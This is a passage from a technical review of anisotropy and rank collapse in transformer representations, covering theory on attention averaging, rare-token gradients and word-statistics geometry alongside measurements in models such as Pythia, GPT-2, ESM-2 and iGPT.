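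In the limit, all tokens in the text have the same vector, so their cosine similarity is 1 and their centred rank is 0. But a second text can converge to a different vector. The theorem therefore implies high similarity between tokens of the same text, which Liu and colleagues measured, but not necessarily between words from different texts, which Ethayarajh measured. The proof also assumes that every token attends to every other. In a decoder-only model, the first token attends only to itself and the second only to itself and the first, so their attention weights differ even if their scores are the same, and the proof no longer establishes the cubic rate.

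The bound falls to zero with depth if c times the square of R's starting size is below 1. For inputs with small R, Dong and colleagues give the simpler condition that c is below 1. With 12 heads and 64 coordinates per query, that requires w to be below 1/6. They consider the condition too pessimistic because they saw collapse far more widely. They removed the skip connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet and ran the networks on 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. In all three networks, the ratio of R to the size of the whole table fell rapidly with depth, both before and after training. The feed-forward parts did not seem to slow the fall. However, those parts had learned to process vectors that came through skip connections, and Dong and colleagues expected slower collapse if the networks were retrained without skip connections.

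Feed-forward parts loosen the bound by multiplying c by the most they can stretch a distance. Skip connections have a larger effect, because they let a vector bypass any layer. A network with 12 layers and one head per layer has 4,096 routes from input to output. Only one passes through all 12 attention layers, and another skips them all, leaving the original vectors unchanged. Dong and colleagues proved that with skip connections, infinitely many choices of weights keep R from shrinking at any depth. Their simplest example sets the value matrices to zero, which switches attention off. The proof therefore shows that collapse is not inevitable, but it gives little information about typical weights. The researchers left a tighter bound as an open problem.

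Normalisation does not restore lost rank either, since rescaling vectors and subtracting the mean of their coordinates cannot create new independent directions.

### A narrow cone with full rank

Skip connections can preserve rank and still let a narrow cone form. Suppose that a text has 100 tokens whose vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles. Every token attends equally to all of them, so each layer computes the mean of the 100 vectors, and the skip connection adds this mean to every vector. The mean doubles in length at each layer, while each token's deviation from it stays the same. The squared length of the mean starts at 1/100 and reaches $4^L/100$ after L layers, and the squared length of a deviation is always 99/100. The cosine similarity of any two tokens is therefore

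$$\frac{4^L-1}{4^L+99}$$

| Layers | Average cosine similarity | Rank, after centring | Participation ratio, without centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 99 | 37 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 99 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 99 | 1.05 |

After six layers almost all the vectors' length lies along one direction, but the differences between the tokens have not changed at all. The centred vectors have equal variance in all 99 directions, so their effective rank is 99. The relative measure that Dong and colleagues plotted would fall here too, from almost 1 to 0.15 if we use Euclidean length. So either a growing offset or disappearing differences between tokens can make that measure low.

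The example omits the value matrix, the learned matrix that transforms the vectors before attention averages them. Suppose each layer has a random value matrix that preserves lengths, as might roughly be true in an untrained model. In a space with many dimensions, the transformed mean is nearly perpendicular to the original, so the squared length of the common part doubles at each layer instead of quadrupling. The average cosine is then 0.39 after six layers and 0.98 after twelve. If the matrix also shrinks vectors to a tenth of their length, the cosine is only about 0.001 after twelve layers. Before training, the same architecture can therefore have a narrow cone or practically none, depending on the scale of its random weights.

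If the value matrix reversed the sign of every vector, the layer would subtract the mean and centre the vectors in a single step. Training can therefore remove a common offset using the same mechanism that created it.

### Clustering on a sphere

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, analysed a model that keeps skip connections and normalisation. They treat the tokens as particles on a sphere of radius 1 and the layers as continuous time. Token i moves with velocity

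$$\dot x_i=P_{x_i}\Big(\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_j e^{\beta\,x_i\cdot x_j}\,x_j\Big)$$

$Z_i$ normalises the exponentials into attention weights that sum to 1, and β sets how much more weight similar tokens receive. The projection $P_{x_i}$ removes the part of the motion that would take the token off the sphere. The basic model has one attention head, no feed-forward layers, and query, key and value matrices equal to the identity.

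Geshkovski and colleagues cite a theorem from earlier work that, in three or more dimensions, all the tokens converge to a single point for every β and almost every starting position. They also show that convergence is exponentially fast if the tokens start at random positions and the space has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens.

The proof of the speed result first finds a direction w that has a positive dot product with every token, so that all the tokens lie in one hemisphere. With enough dimensions, such a direction exists for random vectors with probability 1. Attention pulls the token farthest from w towards an average of tokens that are no farther from w, so its dot product with w cannot fall. The smallest dot product therefore never falls, and the tokens can settle only at a common point. The argument requires only that the attention weights are positive, so it works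 for any query and key matrices.

This result requires the value matrix to be the identity. If it were the negative identity, every token would move in the opposite direction, and nearby tokens would drift apart. An earlier paper, *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023), showed that the eigenvalues of the value matrix determine what kind of shape the tokens approach, and that the initial tokens determine where the clusters form.

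If the tokens start at right angles, all pairs keep the same cosine similarity γ throughout, for any β. Geshkovski and colleagues derived an equation for how γ changes. If β is 0, so that every token attends equally to all n tokens, its solution is

$$\gamma(t)=\frac{e^{2t}-1}{e^{2t}+n-1}$$

This is the formula from the 100-token example with $e^{2t}$ in place of $4^L$, so one layer of the example corresponds to about 0.69 units of time. Equal cosines also imply that the centred vectors have equal variance in n − 1 directions, so they shrink towards a point without losing rank at any finite depth. From this starting position, the clustering theorem describes a narrowing cone with no loss of dimensions.

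Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, and Geshkovski and colleagues proved that the similarities between them follow almost the same curve. For $n$ tokens and hidden width $d$, this holds with probability at least $1-2n^2d^{-1/64}$, which is above zero for two tokens only if the width exceeds $2^{192}$. No real model is nearly that wide, so the practical support comes from their simulations with 32 tokens, which matched the curve better as the width grew.

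With larger β, tokens often gather in several clusters, which later merge. Geshkovski and colleagues saw two temporary clusters at β = 4 and three at β = 9 for tokens on a circle. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2024), in *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models*, proved that long-lived intermediate states like these exist when a very large number of tokens start out almost evenly spread. A model with a few dozen layers might stop in such a state. Three tight clusters span at most two dimensions after centring, so representations in this phase would have low rank but not necessarily a high average cosine similarity. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, calculated exact clustering rates for tokens at equal angles and showed that common normalisation schemes change them.

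Geshkovski and colleagues plotted the dot products between tokens of one Wikipedia paragraph in a trained model, ALBERT XLarge v2. The values gathered near 1 over its 24 layers, and more did when the researchers ran 48. ALBERT is unusually close to the theory because all its layers share the same weights. Most language models learn different weights for each layer, so one layer can pull tokens together and the next can push them apart.

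### Rare tokens and the common enemy

Explanations based on the loss start at the other end of the model, with the unembedding matrix. Gao, He and colleagues proposed one in 2019, which Machina and Mercer restate and criticise. If h is the final hidden representation, $W_j$ is the unembedding vector of token j, and y is the correct next token, the loss at one position is

$$\ell=-h\cdot W_y+\ln\sum_j\exp(h\cdot W_j)$$

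If a token k is so rare that it is never the correct answer in the training text, its vector $W_k$ appears only inside the sum, so the loss falls whenever $h\cdot W_k$ falls. If some direction v has a negative dot product with every hidden representation, moving $W_k$ along v reduces the loss at every position in the text, however far $W_k$ has already moved, so no finite $W_k$ minimizes the loss. The same is true of every other token this rare, so their vectors tend to end up far from the origin on the same side.

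Such a direction nearly always exists if the model ends with layer normalisation. This step computes $h_i=g_iz_i+b_i$, where the coordinates $z_i$ sum to zero and g and b are the learned scale and shift. Dividing each $h_i$ by $g_i$ and adding up gives

$$\sum_i\frac{h_i}{g_i}=\sum_i z_i+\sum_i\frac{b_i}{g_i}=\sum_i\frac{b_i}{g_i}$$

The result is the same for every token in every text. If it is not zero, all the final hidden representations lie on one side of the origin, and either the vector with coordinates $1/g_i$ or its negative serves as v. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean or add b, so models that use it have no such guarantee.

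Vectors that share a side can still point in very different directions. If every $g_i$ equals g, every $b_i$ equals g/10, and the vectors are otherwise evenly spread, their average cosine similarity is about 0.01. To reach 0.9, every $b_i$ would have to equal 3g. The condition that Gao and colleagues needed is almost always true, but it can hold even when the vectors look isotropic.

Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021), in *Too Much in Common*, turned from the best possible solution to the steps of training. With learning rate δ, and with $p_k$ as the probability that the model gives to token k, plain gradient descent changes each unembedding vector by

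$$\Delta W_k=\begin{cases}\;\;\,\delta\,(1-p_k)\,h & \text{if } k \text{ is the correct token}\\ -\delta\,p_k\,h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The correct token's vector moves towards the hidden state h, and all the others move away from h along the same line, which Biś and colleagues call the common enemy effect. Over many steps the vectors acquire shared components. They describe the outcome as a drift in common directions instead of a narrow cone.

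However, the changes sum to zero over the vocabulary because the probabilities sum to 1. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the mean row of the unembedding matrix, so a common offset for the entire vocabulary needs another cause. If the rare tokens drift one way, the frequent tokens must move the other way. The average cosine can still rise, because it gives every token equal weight and a few frequent tokens that move far can balance thousands of rare ones that move slightly.

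Machina and Mercer raise several objections to the idea that this effect steadily produces anisotropy. One is that all the changes are small if the model gives the correct token a probability near 1. This weakens the drift but cannot stop it, because ordinary text often allows several continuations, and no model can give them all a probability near 1.

Machina and Mercer also point out that a batch contains many different hidden representations, whose pushes can cancel if the representations are spread evenly around the origin. Suppose that a rare token has about the same probability at each of T positions, and that the hidden representations have an offset m and a typical deviation of length s. The pushes from the offset add up to a length proportional to $T\lVert m\rVert$, while those from the deviations add up like a random walk, to about $\sqrt T\,s$. Even if the offset is only 1% of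 the typical deviation, the two totals are equal after 10,000 positions, and after a million the offset's total is ten times that of the deviations. Cancellation therefore keeps the combined push small only if the offset is extremely small or keeps changing direction. They also note that the pushes reinforce one another when the hidden representations already share a direction. What starts this process remains unclear.

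Machina and Mercer's objection about the optimiser is harder to assess. They are right that the simple equation misdescribes real training, because most transformers train with Adam, which scales the change to each weight according to that weight's past gradients. Rare tokens usually receive tiny gradients, and Adam enlarges the resulting steps. The changes then no longer sum to zero, so the mean row can move. Accounting for Adam may therefore strengthen the predicted drift instead of removing it.

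The larger Pythia models are the strongest evidence against the claim that anisotropy is inevitable. Machina and Mercer found them close to isotropic, although these models have a final layer normalisation and were trained with the usual loss.

Even where the drift occurs, it need not affect the hidden representations. Adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding matrix shifts all the scores by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. But if the model uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding (called tying), every input vector also contains the shared component, and the skip connections can carry it through the layers' hidden representations.

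*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* proposes that language occupies a thin curved sheet inside the full vector space. On this account, training keeps frequent words near their usual places on the sheet, and the gradient points mostly along it, so the vectors vary increasingly along the same few directions. In early training snapshots of several models, the main directions in which token vectors first moved carried much more of the later gradient than equally large sets of directions at right angles to them. This fits the proposed mechanism, although a gradient concentrated in a few directions would look the same if the sheet were flat.

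### Circles and curves from word statistics

Representations of small groups of related words can form recognisable shapes. The months lie roughly on a circle in some language models, and historical years lie along a curve. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) traced these shapes to how often words appear near each other.

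Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words i and j occur close together, and $P_i$ the probability of word i. The quantity

$$M_{ij}\approx\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance would produce. Word2Vec and similar methods approximately find word vectors whose dot products reproduce M. The principal directions of the vectors are then the leading eigenvectors of M.

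Karkada and colleagues assume that M depends only on the distance between two words on some scale, such as the number of months between them. They call this translation symmetry. January and February would be as strongly associated as June and July, and each row of the table of months would be the row above it shifted by one place. Multiplying such a table by a wave that fits a whole number of times into the year returns the same wave:

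$$\sum_j C(i-j)\cos(\omega j)=\Big(\sum_r C(r)\cos(\omega r)\Big)\cos(\omega i)$$

Here C is the association at a given distance, and ω is a multiple of 2π/12. Cosine waves are therefore eigenvectors, and sine waves have the same eigenvalues. When association falls smoothly with distance, slow waves have the largest eigenvalues. The slowest cosine and sine waves give month i the coordinates $\cos(2\pi i/12)$ and $\sin(2\pi i/12)$, which trace a circle, and faster waves add small ripples to it.

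In Wikipedia, the association between months falls roughly exponentially with distance. If a full cycle has length 2 and σ is the distance over which association falls by a factor of e, the variance of the n-th pair of waves is proportional to $1/(1+\pi^2n^2\sigma^2)$. With σ = 1 and many evenly spaced words, the first pair, which forms a circle, holds 59% of the variance. The whole curve has a participation ratio of about 5.3, although its intrinsic dimension is 1.

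Years do not wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve with ripples. Karkada and colleagues found both predicted shapes in word vectors computed from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and in the hidden representations of Google's Gemma 2 2B. For Gemma, they used the last token of short prompts that ended in the month or year. The curve of years in the Wikipedia vectors has kinks at the two world wars. These kinks support the theory because its assumption fails there, as the large number of articles about the wars makes some years unlike their neighbours.

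Karkada and colleagues tested how much the circle depends on sentences that mention two months. In the table of co-occurrences, they replaced the observed frequency of every pair of months with the frequency expected by chance, which set those pairs' entries in M to zero. They then recomputed word vectors with 1,000 coordinates for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, leaving out "May", which is also a verb. They describe this change as equivalent to removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but they did not delete any text or retrain a language model. Deleting those sentences would also remove the other words in them and so change more of the table.

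The months still form a circle when the table entries for pairs of months are changed, because many other words are also seasonal. "Ski" occurs near "December" more often than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The eigenvalues for the yearly waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while pairs of months fill only 144 entries. Karkada and colleagues proved that the effect of changing a fixed number of entries vanishes as the number of seasonal words grows. In a smaller test, ten highly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

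The proofs cover fixed word vectors, and Gemma is only a comparison. They also assume that M has no negative eigenvalues, whereas the Wikipedia table has about as many negative as positive ones. Karkada and colleagues weakened this assumption in a second version of the theory, which they used to explain why their predictions match the relative sizes of the waves better than the absolute sizes. Most importantly, a circle of twelve words barely constrains the geometry of the whole vocabulary, which can have a high effective rank even if hundreds of such groups lie on simple curves.

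### Predictions for untrained, small and large models

None of these theories contains model size as a single variable, but each implies something about how size and training should matter.

| Explanation | Untrained model | Small trained model | Large trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging by attention | Tokens of one text grow more alike with depth, quickly or hardly at all depending on the random weights | Few layers limit the averaging, and learned value matrices can strengthen or reverse it | More layers allow more averaging, with the same possibility of reversal |
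| Pushes on rare tokens | No drift | Drift, stronger while predictions remain uncertain | Smaller pushes if predictions are more confident, but often more training steps |
| Word statistics | No circles or curves that follow meaning | Circles and curves from the slowest waves | The same main shapes, with finer ripples |

In the attention theories, extra depth favours collapse, while extra width favours less of it. Dong and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer to follow two arcs of a circle, then applied the layer repeatedly to its own output. Without skip connections or feed-forward parts, the two paths merged at a width of 32, but the effect was hardly visible at 128. They explain this by the larger weight norms of wider models, which loosen their bound. Large models are usually both wider and deeper, so the theory does not predict which way the geometry will change as a family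 of models grows.

Cosine similarity also depends on the length of the measured text. In the averaging example, six layers give a similarity of 0.98 for 100 tokens but 0.80 for 1,000. Researchers who compare models on texts of different lengths could therefore mistake an effect of length for an effect of architecture.

A model that learns only the leading eigenvectors of the word statistics already has the main shape, so extra width adds less than one might expect. Karkada and colleagues found that word vectors with few coordinates reflected the geography of the US states more accurately than vectors with many. Two models trained on similar text should share these shapes even if one has a strong common offset and the other has none.

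Under the loss explanation, tying the embedding and unembedding matrices confounds comparisons between models of different sizes. According to Machina and Mercer, a separate unembedding matrix can add 50% to the parameters of a small model but adds only 0.4% to Llama-2-70B. Designers therefore have more reason to tie the matrices in small models, and a narrow cone in a small tied model could come from the tying instead of the size.

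## Whether released models keep their vectors in a narrow cone

The evidence for narrow cones began with ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, which were released in 2018 and 2019. Ethayarajh fed them sentences from a collection of sentence-similarity tasks and, at every layer, estimated the average cosine similarity between the vectors of 1,000 randomly chosen words. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then climbed steeply to nearly 1 in layer 12. The average also tended to be higher in the upper layers of BERT and ELMo, although BERT's fell considerably in its last layer. By this measure, only ELMo's input layer was isotropic. That layer builds each word's vector from the word's letters and ignores the rest of the sentence.

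Ethayarajh also found that in GPT-2, words from the same sentence were no more similar than words from different sentences. If attention had only pulled the tokens of each text towards their own average, as in the theorem of Dong and colleagues, words from the same sentence should have been more similar. An offset common to all texts fits this result better, and Timkey and van Schijndel traced nearly all of the similarity in GPT-2's last layer to three rogue dimensions. In ELMo, words from the same sentence grew more alike in upper layers, which is closer to what the averaging theory predicts, although ELMo has no self-attention.

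Vectors that lie in a narrow cone can still be arranged in different ways inside it. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, found isolated clusters and low-dimensional curved surfaces in models such as BERT, and argued that the vectors are isotropic within each cluster. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy*, grouped the vectors of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 into clusters and subtracted each cluster's mean from its vectors. BERT and RoBERTa became almost isotropic, but GPT-2 remained far from isotropic, which contradicts Cai and colleagues. Rajaee and Pilehvar suggested that the results disagree because Cai and colleagues measured isotropy with cosine similarity. This is plausible, since subtracting a cluster's mean brings the average cosine similarity between its vectors to about 0 even if they lie nearly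 along a line.

Vectors can also be isotropic within each cluster and still lie in a narrow cone. Subtracting a cluster's mean removes both what distinguishes that cluster from the others and the offset shared by all clusters, which can place the whole cloud far to one side of the origin.

### Characters, speech and images

Godey and colleagues tested whether rare tokens are the sole cause of the cone. If they are, models that work with characters or bytes should be much less prone to it, because they have few rare symbols. The researchers measured average cosine similarity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in CharacterBERT, ByT5, MANTa-LM and two versions of CANINE. Every model was clearly anisotropic in at least one layer. The three that both read and predict only characters or bytes seemed to have higher similarity than the two that predict words or pieces of words.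 Similarity was extremely high in ByT5's decoder, the half that generates text, but also in the decoder of T5, the word-piece model that ByT5 adapts.

These results make it unlikely that rare words alone cause the narrow cone, but they do not rule out rare symbols as a cause. Characters also differ greatly in frequency, and 13 of the 256 possible byte values never occur in valid UTF-8 text, so a model that predicts bytes still has tokens that are never the correct answer.

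Godey and colleagues tested three speech models, which take audio rather than text as input, on recordings of people reading sentences aloud. The average cosine between vectors was at least 0.2 in every layer of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) gives an average of 0.46 for wav2vec 2.0, from 1,000 random pairs.

Of the four vision transformers Godey and colleagues tested, BEiT and DeiT were anisotropic in some layers, ViT had low similarity in all its layers, and MiT appeared isotropic throughout. The convolutional networks they tested, which process images with small sliding filters, were mostly isotropic, except for the early layers of ResNet-50. Some of these networks use batch normalisation, which removes a common offset by subtracting each coordinate's mean over a group of inputs, but ConvNeXt was isotropic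 without it.

Two details weaken the contrast with convolutional networks as evidence that self-attention causes the narrow cone. One of the isotropic networks in that group, CvT, is a vision transformer with added convolutions, so it also uses self-attention. The researchers also flattened each convolutional layer's output into one long vector for the whole image, whereas a transformer has a separate vector for each patch.

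Godey and colleagues titled an earlier version of their paper *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), and later changed the title to say that anisotropy is inherent to self-attention. In the researchers' own data, ViT, MiT and CvT are exceptions to that claim, at least if "inherent" means unavoidable.

They also tested whether a common offset accounts for the high similarities. For each model, they correlated the layers' average cosine with the length of their mean vectors. They found no significant correlation in GPT-2, HuBERT, Whisper-base and a few others, and concluded that anisotropy does not always go along with a drift of the vectors. But a high average cosine requires a common direction, so the missing correlation does not rule one out. Average cosine depends on the length of the offset relative to the spread, and both can grow as layers add to the residual stream, so a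 layer with a longer offset can have a lower average cosine.

### Attention before and during training

To study attention without training, Godey and colleagues built a single transformer block with random weights drawn as in BERT. They fed it 16 sequences of 512 vectors from an untrained embedding table, adding the same random vector to every input to imitate a common offset, and repeated this with offsets of different lengths. The outputs were always slightly more similar to one another than the inputs, which agrees with the averaging argument. Because the researchers supplied the offset themselves, the experiment is evidence that an untrained block preserves and slightly strengthens a cone, but not that it creates a narrow one.

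At one offset length, the input and output vectors had the same average length, which was of the same order of magnitude as in trained BERT. Godey and colleagues took this as a hint that a model's representations stabilise near that length. A simpler explanation is that a BERT block ends with layer normalisation, which gives every output vector a length of about 28 (√768) before training, whatever the input.

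Longer offsets also made attention sharper. To see whether the same happens in training, Godey and colleagues followed queries and keys through the checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of BERT reproductions that differ in their random seeds. In almost every head, the average query and the average key became aligned along one axis, pointing the same way in the first layers and opposite ways in the last. The dot product of the two averages grew in magnitude, and attention weights became more concentrated. The researchers proposed that the drift enlarges the attention scores, which helps attention focus on a few tokens.

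Part of this mechanism cannot work as they describe it. If $\bar q$ and $\bar k$ are the average query and key, the score that token i gives to token j, apart from a constant factor, is

$$q_i\cdot k_j=\bar q\cdot\bar k+(q_i-\bar q)\cdot\bar k+\bar q\cdot(k_j-\bar k)+(q_i-\bar q)\cdot(k_j-\bar k)$$

The terms $\bar q\cdot\bar k$ and $(q_i-\bar q)\cdot\bar k$ are the same for every j, so they cancel in the softmax. A large dot product between the two averages therefore has no effect on the attention weights. An average query far from zero can still change the weights through the term $\bar q\cdot(k_j-\bar k)$, which shifts every token's attention toward the same keys, but only if the average query lines up with the differences between keys.

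The queries could drift during training even if the hidden representations did not form a narrow cone. The average query is $W_Q m+b_Q$, where $m$ is the mean hidden representation and $b_Q$ is a learned bias, so training could move the queries by changing $b_Q$ alone while $m$ stayed at zero. Godey and colleagues acknowledged that they had found correlations between factors without identifying causes, and that they had not proved that sharp attention requires anisotropic queries and keys.

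### The Pythia models

Machina and Mercer gave counterexamples to the claim that anisotropy is inherent. They measured average cosine similarity in five sizes of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They used hundreds of millions of sentences from the models' own training text so that rare words would be included. In the 6.9B model, the average after the final normalisation was 0.14, an angle of about 82 degrees. Occurrences of the same token in different contexts had an average similarity of 0.50.

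In the small models (70M and 160M), by contrast, similarity was relatively low in the middle layers and jumped in the last transformer layer and the final normalisation. Their unembedding vectors also formed the narrow cone that earlier theories predicted.

Machina and Mercer measured the unembedding matrices with the partition ratio I(W), which is 1 for an isotropic matrix. Every Pythia model with at least 410 million parameters scored between 0.73 and 0.82, while the highest value they knew of from earlier work was 0.52. The ratio also depends on the scale of the matrix, so smaller weights in Pythia could explain part of the gap. The 6.9B model's low average cosine is not affected by scale.

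The final normalisation lowered similarity in the large Pythia models, which helped make them isotropic. According to the rare-token theory, this same step pushes all hidden representations to one side of the origin. The normalisation's learned shift b was small, both in absolute terms and relative to its learned scale g. During training, the norm of b stayed low in the 410M and 6.9B models while the norm of g rose. In the 70M model, both norms rose as the model became anisotropic. A small shift adds little common offset, but it also can't cancel a large one, so the reduction in similarity probably comes from g, which can shrink the coordinates that carry the offset. Machina and Mercer did not establish whether these parameters shape the unembedding matrix or respond to it.

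Training did not steadily produce a cone in these checkpoints. In both the 70M and the 410M model, the isotropy measure I(W) fell sharply from its value at random initialization and then recovered. In the 70M model it declined again from about a third of the way through training, until the matrix was almost completely anisotropic. In the 6.9B model it declined gradually and levelled off around 0.77. The average cosine in the 410M model's last layer, measured on a collection of emails, fell for two thirds of training, rose, and fell again.

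In the 70M model, task performance fell as isotropy declined. Machina and Mercer found correlations of 0.75 to 0.99 between I(W) and performance on tests ranging from judging the sentiment of a review to answering science questions. In the 6.9B model, the correlation ranged from −0.98 to 0.94 depending on the test, so small changes in isotropy did not predict performance.

### Middle layers and last layers

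Machina and Mercer used a different standard for "isotropic" than Godey and colleagues did. Godey and colleagues described speech models with average cosines of 0.2 or more as very anisotropic, while Machina and Mercer called the Pythia model isotropic with an average cosine of 0.14. By the formula for A, cosines of 0.2 and 0.14 correspond to common offsets of about 0.5 and 0.4 times the spread, a small difference.

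Godey and colleagues compared similarity with what chance would produce. In the 4,096 dimensions of Pythia-6.9B, the cosine of two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, so an average cosine of 0.14 is far above chance. The model is slightly anisotropic by that standard, but its final vectors are far from forming a narrow cone. The same is true of a speech model layer with an average cosine of 0.2.

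The choice of layer explains more of the dispute. In Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B, average similarity was high in the middle layers, especially in 6.9B, and dropped sharply in the last transformer layer and the final normalisation. GPT-2 small's cone, by contrast, is narrowest at the end. Godey and colleagues counted a character model as anisotropic if at least one layer was clearly anisotropic, and Pythia-6.9B would meet that test.

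Newer measurements suggest that released models usually keep their vectors in a narrow cone in the middle of the network. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined 21 models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters from the BLOOM, OPT, XGLM, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families. They ran parallel sentences in ten languages through each model and measured the cosine similarity between 5,000 random pairs of hidden representations per layer. At the layer where a model's languages overlapped most, the average was at least 0.86 in every model and reached 0.99 in several, including Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B. Such a cone does not require multilingual training, since OPT learned mainly from English text, while Qwen3 learned from 119 languages and dialects.

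A cone this narrow need not harm a model or confine its vectors to a few dimensions. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 had the most extreme values and also did best at applying what they had learned in English to other languages. OPT-6.7B had an average cosine of 0.99, yet covering 98% of its variance still took 3,477 principal directions.

The last layer of Pythia-6.9B does not keep its vectors in a narrow cone, so it is false that every layer of a transformer language model does. There is much better support for the claim that the middle layers do. Pythia-410M is the most interesting model to check, because Machina and Mercer describe the similarity between its vectors as relatively low in most layers, with a gradual rise and fall towards the end.

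### Input and unembedding matrices

*Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) compared the input embedding matrices of six recent models, not their hidden representations. It reported that the matrix of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times as anisotropic as that of the next most anisotropic model.

| Model | Parameters | Input and unembedding matrices | Length of the mean input vector | Average cosine of input vectors |
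|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 135 million | shared | 2.18 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | shared | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1 billion | shared | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion | separate | 21.99 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | separate | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | separate | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The factor of 60 compares the length of GPT-OSS's mean vector with that of Llama's, which is the next longest only if SmolLM2 is left out. With SmolLM2 included, the factor is 10. More importantly, the length of a mean vector depends on the scale of the matrix. The average cosine of GPT-OSS is only 0.05, so by the formula for A its typical input vector has a length of nearly 100, compared with about 1 for Llama. GPT-OSS's input vectors are unusually long, but they point in widely different directions. SmolLM2, the smallest of the six models, has by far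 the strongest common direction.

Shravan listed GPT-OSS as a model with tied embedding and unembedding matrices and suggested that tying partly explains its long mean vector. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 1.16 billion parameters for embedding and unembedding together. One matrix with 2,880 coordinates for each of 201,088 tokens has 0.58 billion entries, so the model must have two separate matrices. With this correction, the three models with separate matrices have the three lowest average cosines. They are also the three largest models, so the comparison does not separate the effect of tying from that of size.

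The Pythia models help separate the effect of size from that of tying, because all of them have separate input and unembedding matrices. Machina and Mercer found nearly isotropic input matrices in every size, even in the 70M model, whose unembedding matrix became almost completely anisotropic. Small size alone therefore does not produce a cone among input vectors. A likely explanation is that the cone forms in the unembedding matrix, where the loss acts directly on every token, and that tying copies it to the input.

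Lopardo and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, provide some support for this. They compared similar models with and without tying, including two training runs of OLMo-1B. According to Shravan's summary, the shared matrix in tied models resembled the unembedding matrices of untied models more than their input matrices, because gradients from the output dominate early in training. Besides tying, the two OLMo runs differed in which version of the training text they used.

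Machina and Mercer instead suggested that having separate embedding and unembedding matrices makes the unembedding matrix more isotropic. The most isotropic models they tested, the large Pythias and GPT-NeoX-20B, have separate matrices, while OPT-6.7B and Falcon-7B use one matrix for both. But Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M also have separate matrices and were the least isotropic. GPT-NeoX-20B was clearly less isotropic than the large Pythias despite a similar architecture and training text. Machina and Mercer also mention a later model that has separate matrices but poor isotropy, and that does not end with layer normalisation. They called for an ablation study in which the models differ only in whether the two matrices are tied.

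*Representational Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing token vectors. Tying doesn't fully explain the differences between models, because a few tied models keep the overlap between their vectors low and some untied models don't. The structural cause of these differences is still an open question. A cone is therefore not inherent to transformers in either the input or the unembedding matrix, although small models seem more prone to one in the unembedding matrix.

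### What "inherent" can still mean

Self-attention is not necessary for a cone, since ELMo has one without it. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, reported another possible case in Mamba-130M, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. Averaging the model's token outputs over each sentence gave a mean cosine of 0.9966 for sentence pairs from a similarity test, but 0.453 for ten sentences on unrelated topics. Many of the test pairs have related meanings, which raises their similarity, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Mamba's token outputs are therefore weak evidence for or against a cone.

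Self-attention is not sufficient to produce a narrow cone either, as the low similarities in ViT and MiT indicate. The evidence best supports the narrower claim that trained transformer language models usually have a strong common offset in some of their hidden layers. This pattern comes from released models, most of which have similar architectures, training objectives and optimisers, so any of these or their combination could cause it.

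## How many dimensions released models use, layer by layer

Intrinsic dimension can change across layers in similar ways in models with very different average cosine similarities. Schulte and Rügamer compared the last-token representations of different Wikipedia passages and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and about 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B. In all three models, the estimated intrinsic dimension rose through the early layers and fell slightly later on.

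### Protein and image models

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) made an early survey of such layer profiles, using transformers trained on proteins and images rather than ordinary language. They studied ESM-2, which learns to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences, and Image GPT (iGPT), which predicts the colours of an image one after another. At each layer, they averaged the vectors of each sequence to get one point per protein or image, then applied the two-nearest-neighbour estimator to 25,299 proteins and 90,000 images.

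| Model | Parameters | Intrinsic dimension at the first peak | Low point after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 35 million | about 20 | 5–7 |
| ESM-2 | 650 million | about 25 | 5–7 |
| ESM-2 | 3 billion | about 32 | 5–7 |
| iGPT-M | 455 million | about 28 | 22 |
| iGPT-L | 1.4 billion | about 32 | 22 |

The dimension first peaked in roughly the first third of the layers. In ESM-2 it then stayed low for more than half of the network and rose again near the output. The two larger iGPT models had a second, shallower peak, while the smallest had only one, at a dimension of about 25. The largest ESM-2 model had more than five times the hidden width of the smallest (2,560 versus 480), but its peak dimension was only 60% higher.

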